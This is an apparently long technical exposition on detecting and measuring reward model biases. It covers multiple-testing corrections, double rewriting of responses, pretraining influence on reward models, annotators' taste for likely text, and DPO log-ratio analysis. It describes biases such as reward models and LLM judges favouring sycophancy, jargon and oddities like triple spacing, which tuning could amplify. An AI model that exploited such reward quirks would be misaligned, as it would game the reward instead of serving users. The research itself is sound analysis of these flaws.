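If 32 independent features all have true weights of zero and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 = 0.0016. A weight then has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, and the weight on lists would fail even without clustering. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below its rank times 0.0016, and accepts that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted features are false discoveries. That is enough for a shortlist, but a headline claim about one feature calls for the stricter Bonferroni threshold.

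Neither correction helps if the analyst found the features by looking at the same comparisons, because the number of possibilities searched is unknown. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore separate discovery from testing. They looked for features that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, scores highly but a stronger language model disfavours. For each of 20 topics, a language model read sampled responses with their rewards and proposed features. The researchers kept the most promising, asked for variations and repeated the cycle. They then tested the surviving candidates on held-out prompts with a Bonferroni correction, and retested those that passed, using new prompts.

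Seventeen candidates, from seven of the topics, reached the last test. Thirteen still raised the reward significantly at a threshold of 0.01, and for ten of these the judge's dislike was also significant. The other four showed no significant effect on reward, although they had passed a corrected test on held-out data. The last test was stricter, which may explain some of the failures.

One of the ten features was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to propose typos, then doubled words, then extra spacing. An analyst would probably not have listed this feature in advance, but a long search can also turn up such oddities by chance, so the test on unused prompts matters.

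The analyst can also check a weight by shuffling the labels. For each prompt, the analyst randomly either swaps the winner and loser in every comparison or leaves them all unchanged, then reruns the whole procedure, including feature discovery. Any weight this produces is spurious. The analyst repeats this several hundred times and records the largest weight from each run. A real finding should exceed 95% of these values. The repetitions take a lot of compute when a language model searches for the features.

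Retraining with other random seeds shows whether a result depends on the seed. A second sparse autoencoder may divide the same differences between responses into other features, and a second reward model may score them differently. A feature that appears in only one of five runs is a poor basis for any claim. Even a feature that appears in all five may reflect a peculiarity of the dataset, since every run learned from the same comparisons.

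### What a weight on length may stand for

The garlic example used a weight of +0.02 per word. Suppose annotators do not care about length but value completeness, at +0.60 for each relevant point a response covers. If responses tend to cover one more point for every 30 extra words, a regression that omits completeness will give length a weight of about 0.60/30 = 0.02. More data would narrow the interval around 0.02 without moving it towards zero. Adding a measure of completeness to the regression corrects this weight only as far as the measure is accurate.

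An annotator's overall opinion of a response can shape their ratings of such qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual, even though the truth of a statement does not depend on the prompt and they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. In a regression of preference on rated factuality, part of their general dislike of the responses would appear as an effect of factual errors.

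### Rewriting one attribute and scoring again

A reward model will score any text, so an analyst can change one attribute of a response and see how the score changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the attribute's effect as an average treatment effect, the mean change in reward if a response gained the attribute and otherwise stayed the same. The paper uses GPT-4o to write the altered version.

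However, GPT-4o also tidies the text as it rewrites. To measure the resulting error, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect should be close to zero. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel.

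The remedy is to rewrite the review a second time. GPT-4o changed it back to begin with a vowel, and this version, still free of typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions therefore gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of group averages became more negative as typos increased.

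Length shows the same pattern. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, with the rewards for each version. In these eight, being longer appears to add 0.019 to the reward on average when originals are compared with single rewrites, but 0.002 when double rewrites replace the originals. Eight answers are too few for an estimate, but one of them shows where the difference comes from. Its reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened the sloppily typed original, and fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o then shortened it, so most of the gain came from the cleaner prose.

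For several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than those from plain group comparisons. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. If GPT-4o fixed typos only when making a review more positive, the second rewrite would not cancel the effect of those fixes. The attribute must also make sense for the text. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

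### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they prepared 100 questions and pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models, three general language models acting as judges, and people chose between the responses, with three human judgements per pair.

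The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. A model's preference for a feature is not an error if people share it. The reward models favoured the more structured response about as often as people did. They disagreed with the human majority on about 13% of pairs for structure, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

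The average disagreement rate of 39.4% is less bad than it sounds, because the majority vote of three annotators is a noisy measure of which version more people prefer. If 60% of people would prefer one version in every pair, the majority of three will choose it only 65% of the time, and a model that always picked the more popular version would still disagree with the majority on 35% of pairs. This noise cannot push the rate above 50%, so the findings on jargon and vagueness are stronger. Each feature still has a sample of only 100 pairs, however many models or annotators judged them, so a human preference rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

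The rewritten pairs also offer a check on ordinary preference data. When only one of two responses in the reward models' training data used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. People's preference for jargon was weaker in the rewritten pairs, which isolate it. One explanation is that jargon in natural text often comes with expertise, so the weight on jargon would also be confounded. For length, correlations with human choices were similar in the two kinds of data.

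An effect can also depend on the kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that adding lists changed Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 0.02 (margin of error 0.14) on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 (margin of error 0.28) on requests for how-to guides. Both margins pool rewrites by three language models. If the calculation treated the three rewrites for each prompt as independent, clustering by prompt could widen the second margin to as much as 0.48, but the conclusion would still hold.

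Most plausible-sounding explanations of a reward fail such tests. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why one response had scored higher than another. They then added the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. The proportion rose to between 38% and 48% when the explanations came from smaller models trained on the results of earlier tests.

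### What else a rewrite changes

A language model must add content to lengthen an answer. Suppose it corrects grammar whether it lengthens or shortens the answer, raising the reward by 2.0 each time, but adds an example only when lengthening, raising the reward by 0.3. Double rewriting cancels the 2.0 but leaves the 0.3, which the analyst will attribute to length. Some of the 35% to 38% figures in He and colleagues' test may be underestimates for a similar reason, since a clumsy edit can lower the reward even when the explanation is right.

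Researchers have several partial solutions. Wang and colleagues request minimal edits and use models from three companies, reasoning that the models' side effects are less likely to coincide, though they acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation. For features such as verbosity, *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts the change in a matched control rewrite from the change in the attribute rewrite, so that side effects common to both cancel. An analyst can also repeat the typo experiment with any suspected companion, making it more common alongside the attribute in the test data and checking that the estimate doesn't change, but this rules out only the companions tested.

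These answers work well for side effects that occur whatever the rewriting instruction, but less well when the side effect is part of the change, as when lengthening an answer changes its content. A change from bullet points to prose can leave every fact in place, so the evidence on formatting is more convincing than the evidence on length. The findings on length may conflict because Bharadwaj and colleagues added redundant phrases, while Reber and colleagues simply asked for longer answers. A careful claim therefore names the rewriting instruction along with the feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

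Analysts can also alter the reward model's internal activations instead of the text, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does.

### Annotators, reward models and training

"Assertiveness is rewarded" could mean that annotators favour assertive responses, that the reward model scores them higher, or that training on the reward makes a model more assertive, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

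To test whether a feature affects annotators' judgements, researchers have to vary it and ask people to judge the results. Hosking and colleagues did this with hidden instructions that told a model to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Measured against the researchers' own careful annotations, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, but Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main comparison. They also report a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality. That correlation alone does not show whether assertiveness raises the quality rating or good answers seem more assertive.

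A reward model's scores may not match its annotators' preferences, as the results on jargon show. Rewriting responses and rescoring them tests the reward model directly. To test whether a preference in the data caused the reward model's behaviour, one can change the labels and retrain, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals.

Even a correct causal estimate for the reward model is not enough to predict what training will do. In the earlier example with four responses, the reward on lists made hedging rarer even when hedging had no weight of its own. If hedging had a small weight of +0.05, adding a hedge to any response would raise its reward, but the share of hedged responses would still fall from 30% to 27%.

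A feature's rarity in the reference model's responses also matters. In Wang and colleagues' search, triple spacing raised the reward by about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the optimum would multiply the odds of triple spacing by about 60 relative to the same text with normal spacing. If the reference model used triple spacing once in a million responses, it would still be very rare after tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model may never learn some of the biases they found.

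The direct test is to train models on rewards that differ only in the feature, then measure that feature in their outputs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a KL penalty and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four models with different seeds at each setting.

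| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, even though the reward for confidence stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes up words. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change, not ordinary tuning. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap. If it resampled the runs, the intervals are probably too narrow, because four runs are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well.

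Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can replace this kind of test. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, test data and true reward, and differ only in the reference model. The same correction to the reward improves the tuned model in one case, but in another it makes the model worse and shifts it towards a different unwanted feature.

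They found this problem in practice in a published method for removing length bias. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now penalised length, and for three of them this negative correlation was larger in magnitude than the original correlation. Tuning depends on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong measure of whether the method had removed the bias.

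Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing with best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute than a full training run. It draws several responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They recommend using at least two reference models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

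| Claim | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The weight is not zero. | Wald or likelihood-ratio test, or a bootstrap, clustered by prompt or annotator | Treating comparisons that share a prompt as independent |
| The weight is not a product of the search. | Held-out data, corrected thresholds, shuffled labels, other seeds | Discovering and testing a feature on the same comparisons |
| Annotators respond to the feature. | People judge pairs that differ only in that feature | The feature stands for something unmeasured, as length may for completeness |
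| The reward model responds to the feature. | Double rewriting, then rescoring | The rewrite adds something else in one direction only |
| Training on the reward increases the feature. | Train with and without that part of the reward, over several seeds, and count the feature in the outputs | Predicting the change from the weight alone, without the reference model |

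## Finding the base model's influence on the reward

At the optimum, a response's log-probability is its log-probability under the reference model plus its reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. It is tempting to read the reference term as what the model learned in pretraining and the reward term as what annotators wanted. That split is clean only if the developer would have ended up with the same reward after starting from a different pretrained model. A pretrained model can affect the result in three ways:

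- It usually becomes the reference model, after supervised fine-tuning.
- It provides the network from which the developer trains the reward model.
- It gives high probability to familiar, fluent text, and annotators may favour the same text.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes only its direct contribution as the reference. The reward still reflects the network the reward model started from and annotators' preference for likely text. In InstructGPT, the reference and the reward model both descended from GPT-3, so any bias the reward model inherited from GPT-3 would have counted twice.

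### Reward models that start from different networks

Where the comparisons don't cover a way that responses differ, a reward model's score depends largely on what its starting network had already learned.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for this influence in ten leading open reward models, six of which started from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models. They had each reward model score single words as complete answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

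As answers to "the best thing", agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen result from the family with the higher average would rank above one from the other family about 61% of the time.

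Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, but by less in the Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with word lists for five moral concerns. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are harder to interpret as values, because the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. A reward model that scores "tradition" highly in answer to both questions may score that word highly in general. The reversal for agency and communion is better evidence that the models differ in what they treat as good.

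Besides starting from different networks, the ten models vary in size and come from several developers, who trained them on different data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

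They also varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. Larger datasets left smaller gaps, but the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the data had little effect. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap from Llama persisted at the largest data size.

Another developer's two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. This pair therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would need even more data to remove such differences.

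In the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the log-probabilities of 82 agency and communion nouns showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal, which is evidence that the pattern comes from pretraining. A probability-weighted log ratio between the two families was consistent with this. But the controlled runs all started from instruction-tuned models, so swapping Llama for Gemma also swapped one company's instruction tuning for another's. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation), and training the whole network might erase more of the starting model's influence.

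Nearly all the evidence concerns single-word answers, and the 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses, so the comparisons probably constrain the reward least on one-word answers. Christian and colleagues point out that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns. It is still unclear whether a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would disagree as much about two full-length answers to a medical question. The controlled runs also cover only three model families.

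Ranks don't measure how far apart the rewards are, so these results can't be used to predict how much a tuned model would change. Even a small gap could matter, though. If one reward model scores "Freedom" 0.3 above "Love" and another scores it 0.3 below, then with β at 0.1 and the same reference, the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" in the two tuned models would differ by a factor of about 400, or 6 nats in log-odds.

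The starting network also affects how accurately a reward model predicts choices. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models, all on data from HelpSteer2. Within size groups, the best reward model scored 3% to 14% higher on the benchmark RewardBench than the one that started from Llama. In a separate comparison, a reward model that started from the raw pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one that started from the instruction-tuned version scored 83.2. Swapping the starting network can therefore change a feature weight because the new reward model fits the comparisons less well, even if its values are the same. The analyst should check accuracy on held-out comparisons before attributing the change to values.

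### Annotators who prefer likely text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour text that is typical, meaning familiar and easy to process. They cite psychological research on familiarity, such as the finding that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the response does the task, α is the weight on typicality and ε is a term that depends only on the prompt.

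To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on several qualities. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses to a prompt had the same correctness rating. They used the difference in the responses' average log-probability per token to predict, with a logistic regression, which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using log-probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM-4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

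The published odds ratio of 1.42 for Llama implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats per token. A response one standard deviation more likely than its rival would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is for a change from one standard deviation less likely than the rival to one standard deviation more likely.

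They also fitted all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a covariate. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83 because the differences in likelihood are about twice as spread out in the full data. For this reason, the coefficients per nat are the ones to compare between the fits.

### The exponent on the reference probability

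Substituting the reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)] / β)

The prompt term ε cancels. Since exp((α/β) × log π_ref(y)) is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the two reference terms combine:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than one, and tuning makes likely responses even more likely relative to less likely ones of equal quality. If one of two equally good jokes is nine times as likely as the other under the reference model, the ratio stays at nine to one without typicality, as it did for the two correct solutions to a mathematics problem. If α is 0.05 per nat of the whole response's log-probability and β is 0.1, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio becomes 27 to one. Halving β raises the exponent to 2 and the ratio to 81 to one.

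Some of this effect also appears in the feature weights. In the earlier example with four responses, lists have a weight of 0.8 but are less likely than plain text under the reference model. With α at 0.05, the weight on lists in the implicit reward would be 0.75 among direct responses and 0.72 among hedged ones. An analyst who did not allow for typicality would slightly underestimate how much lists improve a response.

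### Why 0.57 cannot go straight into the formula

With β at 0.1, inserting the estimate of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7. This is wrong because the estimate and the formula use different units. The formula uses log π_ref(y), the log-probability of the whole response summed over its tokens, while the regression uses the average per token. Applied to the sum, a weight of 0.57 would reward brevity enormously. If each token had a log-probability of −1 nat, a 100-token response would receive a reward 57 higher than a 200-token one.

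For a response of n tokens, the average is the sum divided by n, so the weight on the sum is 0.57/n and the exponent is

1 + 0.57 / (n × β)

This version applies to comparisons between responses of the same length. For the two jokes, with β at 0.1, it gives:

| Calculation | Exponent | Ratio between the jokes |
|---|---|---|
| No typicality | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 200 tokens each | 1.03 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 20 tokens each | 1.29 | 17 to 1 |
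| 0.57 inserted without conversion | 6.7 | 2.5 million to 1 |

Zhang and colleagues compare an exponent above 1 to a lower sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely text. An exponent of 1.03 corresponds to a temperature of 0.97, and 6.7 to a temperature of 0.15. On these figures, typicality would sharpen the distribution of long responses only slightly, although the estimate may not hold for responses much shorter or longer than those in HelpSteer.

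The reward and the 0.57 must also be in the same units. The 0.57 is in log-odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, not in rating points, so it matches a Bradley–Terry reward model that a developer trained on the same comparisons and did not rescale. A developer who instead trained a reward model to predict ratings from 0 to 4 would need an estimate of α in rating points before dividing by β.

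The derivation further assumes that the model whose likelihood annotators favour is the reference model. Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood with pretrained models, whereas developers usually use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. If annotators favour text that is likely under the pretrained model π_base, the optimum is instead proportional to

π_ref(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

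Tuning would then pull the model towards text that is likely under the pretrained model, even where supervised fine-tuning had moved the reference model away from that text.

### Whether likelihood stands for quality

Two responses with equal correctness ratings can still differ in coherence. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that annotators' coherence ratings correlate strongly with helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the successor dataset, puts the original dataset's correlations with helpfulness at 0.63 for coherence and 0.85 for correctness. A pretrained model is likely to give garbled text a low probability, so matching on correctness alone may leave the effect of coherence in α. Suppose each point of coherence adds 1 to the log-odds, and a response that is more likely by one nat per token is typically 0.3 points more coherent. Coherence would then account for 0.30 of the 0.57.

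The prediction about mode collapse depends on what annotators reward. If they reward likelihood itself, tuning sharpens the distribution even among equally coherent jokes. If they reward coherence, and likelihood merely tends to accompany it, the nine-to-one ratio between two coherent jokes does not change. A positive α in the regression is compatible with either kind of preference.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, show how hard it is to separate likelihood from quality. They tried to use the open model Zephyr to write pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable by 0.77 nats per token, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one story, a map showed a river, the next line said the river had disappeared centuries ago, and the text then asked why it was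 missing from the map.

The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which. Four pairs came from the temperature experiment, and the other four were ordinary stories with the widest gaps in predictability. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a preference for likely text can be a reasonable preference for stories that make sense.

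Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the preferred response was the more likely one in four other preference datasets, using five base models. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above chance. These counts do not control for quality. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, so a preference for likely text there could come directly from a language model.

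A better test would be to add HelpSteer's own ratings of coherence, complexity and verbosity to the regression and see how much of the 0.57 remains. But these ratings are coarse, and an annotator's overall opinion of a response can affect them, as Hosking and colleagues found for factuality. More convincing evidence would come from asking annotators to compare responses that differ in likelihood but that other people have already judged equally coherent and correct.

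### How to detect each influence

| Influence | What to change or add | What to hold fixed | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Tune from a different reference | Reward model and β | The tuned models differ although the rewards are identical |
| Reward model's starting network | Train from a different network | Comparisons and training settings | Reward differences within a prompt vary more between networks than between seeds |
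| Annotators' taste for likely text | Add base log-likelihood to a regression on human choices | Length and measures of quality | The coefficient on likelihood stays positive |

To test the base model's influence, an analyst should train several reward models from each base model, using different seeds, and compare their scores on the same responses. Raw scores may be on different scales, so it is safer to compare ranks or ratios of feature weights. Identical training settings can suit one base model better than another, so Ahrabian and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each. Running the test with both shared and separately chosen learning rates would show whether the result depends on that choice.

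The regression on likelihood needs a term for length. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to lower the average loss. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without their prompts, a one-word story, "Silence", had a loss of 6.2 nats per token, compared with an average of about 2 for ordinary stories. They fixed this by putting the prompt in front of each story before scoring it, and also included the difference in log length in their regressions.

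Their regressions, which predicted the choices of language models acting as judges, illustrate another difficulty. For the final version of OLMo-2, a story that was less predictable by one nat per token was 6.9 percentage points less likely to win. But every pair compared stories from two training stages, and later stages produced more predictable stories. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression, the estimate changed from −6.9 to +1.1 points. They concluded that the data could not distinguish a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories by particular versions of the model. Preference data that mix responses from several models carry the same risk.

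A correlation between a reward model's scores and base log-likelihood could come from the annotators or from the network the reward model started from. To separate the two, an analyst can first regress the human choices on likelihood, without using the reward model. The analyst can then regress the reward model's scores on likelihood under two pretrained models, the starting network and an unrelated one. If annotators simply like familiar text, both likelihoods should predict the scores about equally well, much as Zhang and colleagues got similar estimates from Llama and GLM. If the starting network has influenced the scores, its likelihood should predict them better than it predicts the human choices.

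Adding likelihood to a regression can also shrink the other weights, as adding length shrank the weight on lists in the LMArena data. If annotators like lists partly because lists are familiar, the new weight on lists measures only the rest of their appeal.

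## Measuring and reading the shift from base to tuned model

The formula for the optimum turns a reward into a tuned model. An analyst who has the tuned model and its reference can use the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, and the second is a constant for the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A language model assigns a log-probability to any text, so the analyst can calculate an implicit reward even for a response that neither model would write in practice.

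### Direct preference optimisation

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues took the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models and put the implicit reward where the reward model's score would go. For each pair, the loss becomes

−log σ(β × log [π(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen)] − β × log [π(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected)])

Training adjusts the language model itself until its log ratios predict the annotators' choices.

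In the garlic example with β at 0.1, the model starts training identical to its reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 3 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the implicit rewards differ by 0.8, the predicted preference for the chosen answer is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. Each training step weights the pair's gradient by the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

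The loss would also be 0.37 if the log ratio were −2 nats for the chosen response and −10 nats for the rejected one. DPO therefore fits the difference between the two log ratios but does not determine the value of either.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model equals the implicit reward of some language model, up to a constant for each prompt. A DPO-tuned model is also, by construction, exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. However, that reward may not match the annotators' preferences, especially for responses unlike any they compared.

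### Scoring a response under both models

To measure a shift, the analyst gives both models the same prompt and the same finished response and records the log-probability of each token. Neither model generates anything. Subtracting the reference model's figure from the tuned model's gives a log ratio for each token, and these add up to the log ratio of the response. Here is an invented case with a one-word answer:

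| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.182 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.105 |
| End of response | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.079 |
| Whole response | 0.0075 | 0.0648 | +2.156 |

The tuned model is only slightly more likely to write "Yes", but eight times as likely to stop there. An analyst who left out the end-of-response token would get 0.077 and miss the shift towards short answers.

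Both models must receive identical tokens. Models from one family usually share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but Llama and Gemma split text differently, so a token-by-token comparison between them can only use tokens in both vocabularies. The chat template, the markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, should match the one used in training. A raw base model may not have been trained on these markers, so the log ratio may partly measure how unfamiliar the format is. The reference model also needs its original settings, such as the sharpened probabilities that Ziegler and colleagues used.

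Small changes in token log-probabilities add up over a long response. If tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats, a 500-token response would gain 5 nats, which adds 0.5 to the implicit reward when β is 0.1. Dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens makes this uniform drift visible, but the result is no longer the implicit reward and can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 5, and another has 20 tokens and a log ratio of 2. With the same β, the longer response has the higher implicit reward by 0.3, but the shorter one has twice the log ratio per token.

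### Which model wrote the responses

The log ratio of a given response is the same whichever model generated it, but the average log ratio depends on which model the responses were sampled from. Over responses from the tuned model, the average is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q\** that over responses from the reference model, it is minus the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which is never positive. In the earlier example with four responses, the two averages are +0.385 and −0.379. If someone reports that tuning made typical responses less likely, the reason may simply be that the responses were sampled from the reference model.

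This explains why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training, although the method is supposed to favour them. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on those same responses, so the responses resemble samples from the reference, and their average log ratio has to fall as the trained model moves away from it. Rafailov and colleagues saw this when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. The log ratios of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the supervised fine-tuning, the average log ratio showed little trend, and the log ratio of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

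Feature comparisons also depend on which model produced the responses. In the four-response example, a list adds exactly 1.6 nats when hedging is held fixed. But the average log ratio of lists exceeds that of plain answers by 1.71 nats over the reference model's responses and by 1.67 over the tuned model's, because hedging is not equally common in lists and plain answers, and the difference varies between the models. A regression on features can remove this error, but it needs examples of every combination, and the reference model may hardly ever produce what tuning has made common. Sampling from both models and reporting the two sets separately is safer.

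### What a token's log ratio measures

It is tempting to colour each token of a response by its log ratio and read the colours as rewards. At the optimum they are something else. Suppose the reward arrives only when the response is complete, and let s be a partial response. Define its value as

V(s) = β × log [average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing s]

This is an expected future reward, tilted towards the better endings. For a finished response V is the reward itself, and for the bare prompt it is β log Z. Adding up the optimal probabilities of all responses that begin with s gives

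π*(s) = π_ref(s) × exp(V(s)/β) / Z

Now write the same equation for s followed by one more token a, and divide it by this one. The result is the probability of that token, and taking logarithms gives

β × log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

A token's log ratio, multiplied by β, is therefore the change in expected future value due to that token. Rafailov and colleagues derive the general version, which adds any reward for the token itself to this change. Summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's reward minus β log Z. *2D-DPO* (2024) sets out this algebra line by line.

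Suppose, for example, that the reference model opens its answer with "Sorry" 30% of the time and with "Sure" otherwise. Every answer that opens with "Sorry" is a refusal and earns a reward of −1. Half of those that open with "Sure" are careful and earn 1, and the other half are careless and earn 0. With β at 0.5, the value is 0.545 before the first token and −1 after "Sorry". The log ratio of "Sorry" is therefore (−1 − 0.545)/0.5 = −3.091, and tuning lowers its probability from 30% to 1.4%. All the later tokens in the refusal have log ratios of zero, because every answer that opens with "Sorry" earns the same reward.

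Now change only the reference model, so that half of its answers beginning with "Sorry" continue "to hear that" and go on to give careful help worth 1. The refusal keeps its wording and its reward of −1, but its log ratios move:

| Reference model | "Sorry" | Token where the refusal becomes certain | Later tokens | Whole refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" always leads to a refusal | −3.091 | Same token | 0 | −3.091 |
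| "Sorry" leads to a refusal half the time | −0.077 | −3.325 | 0 | −3.402 |

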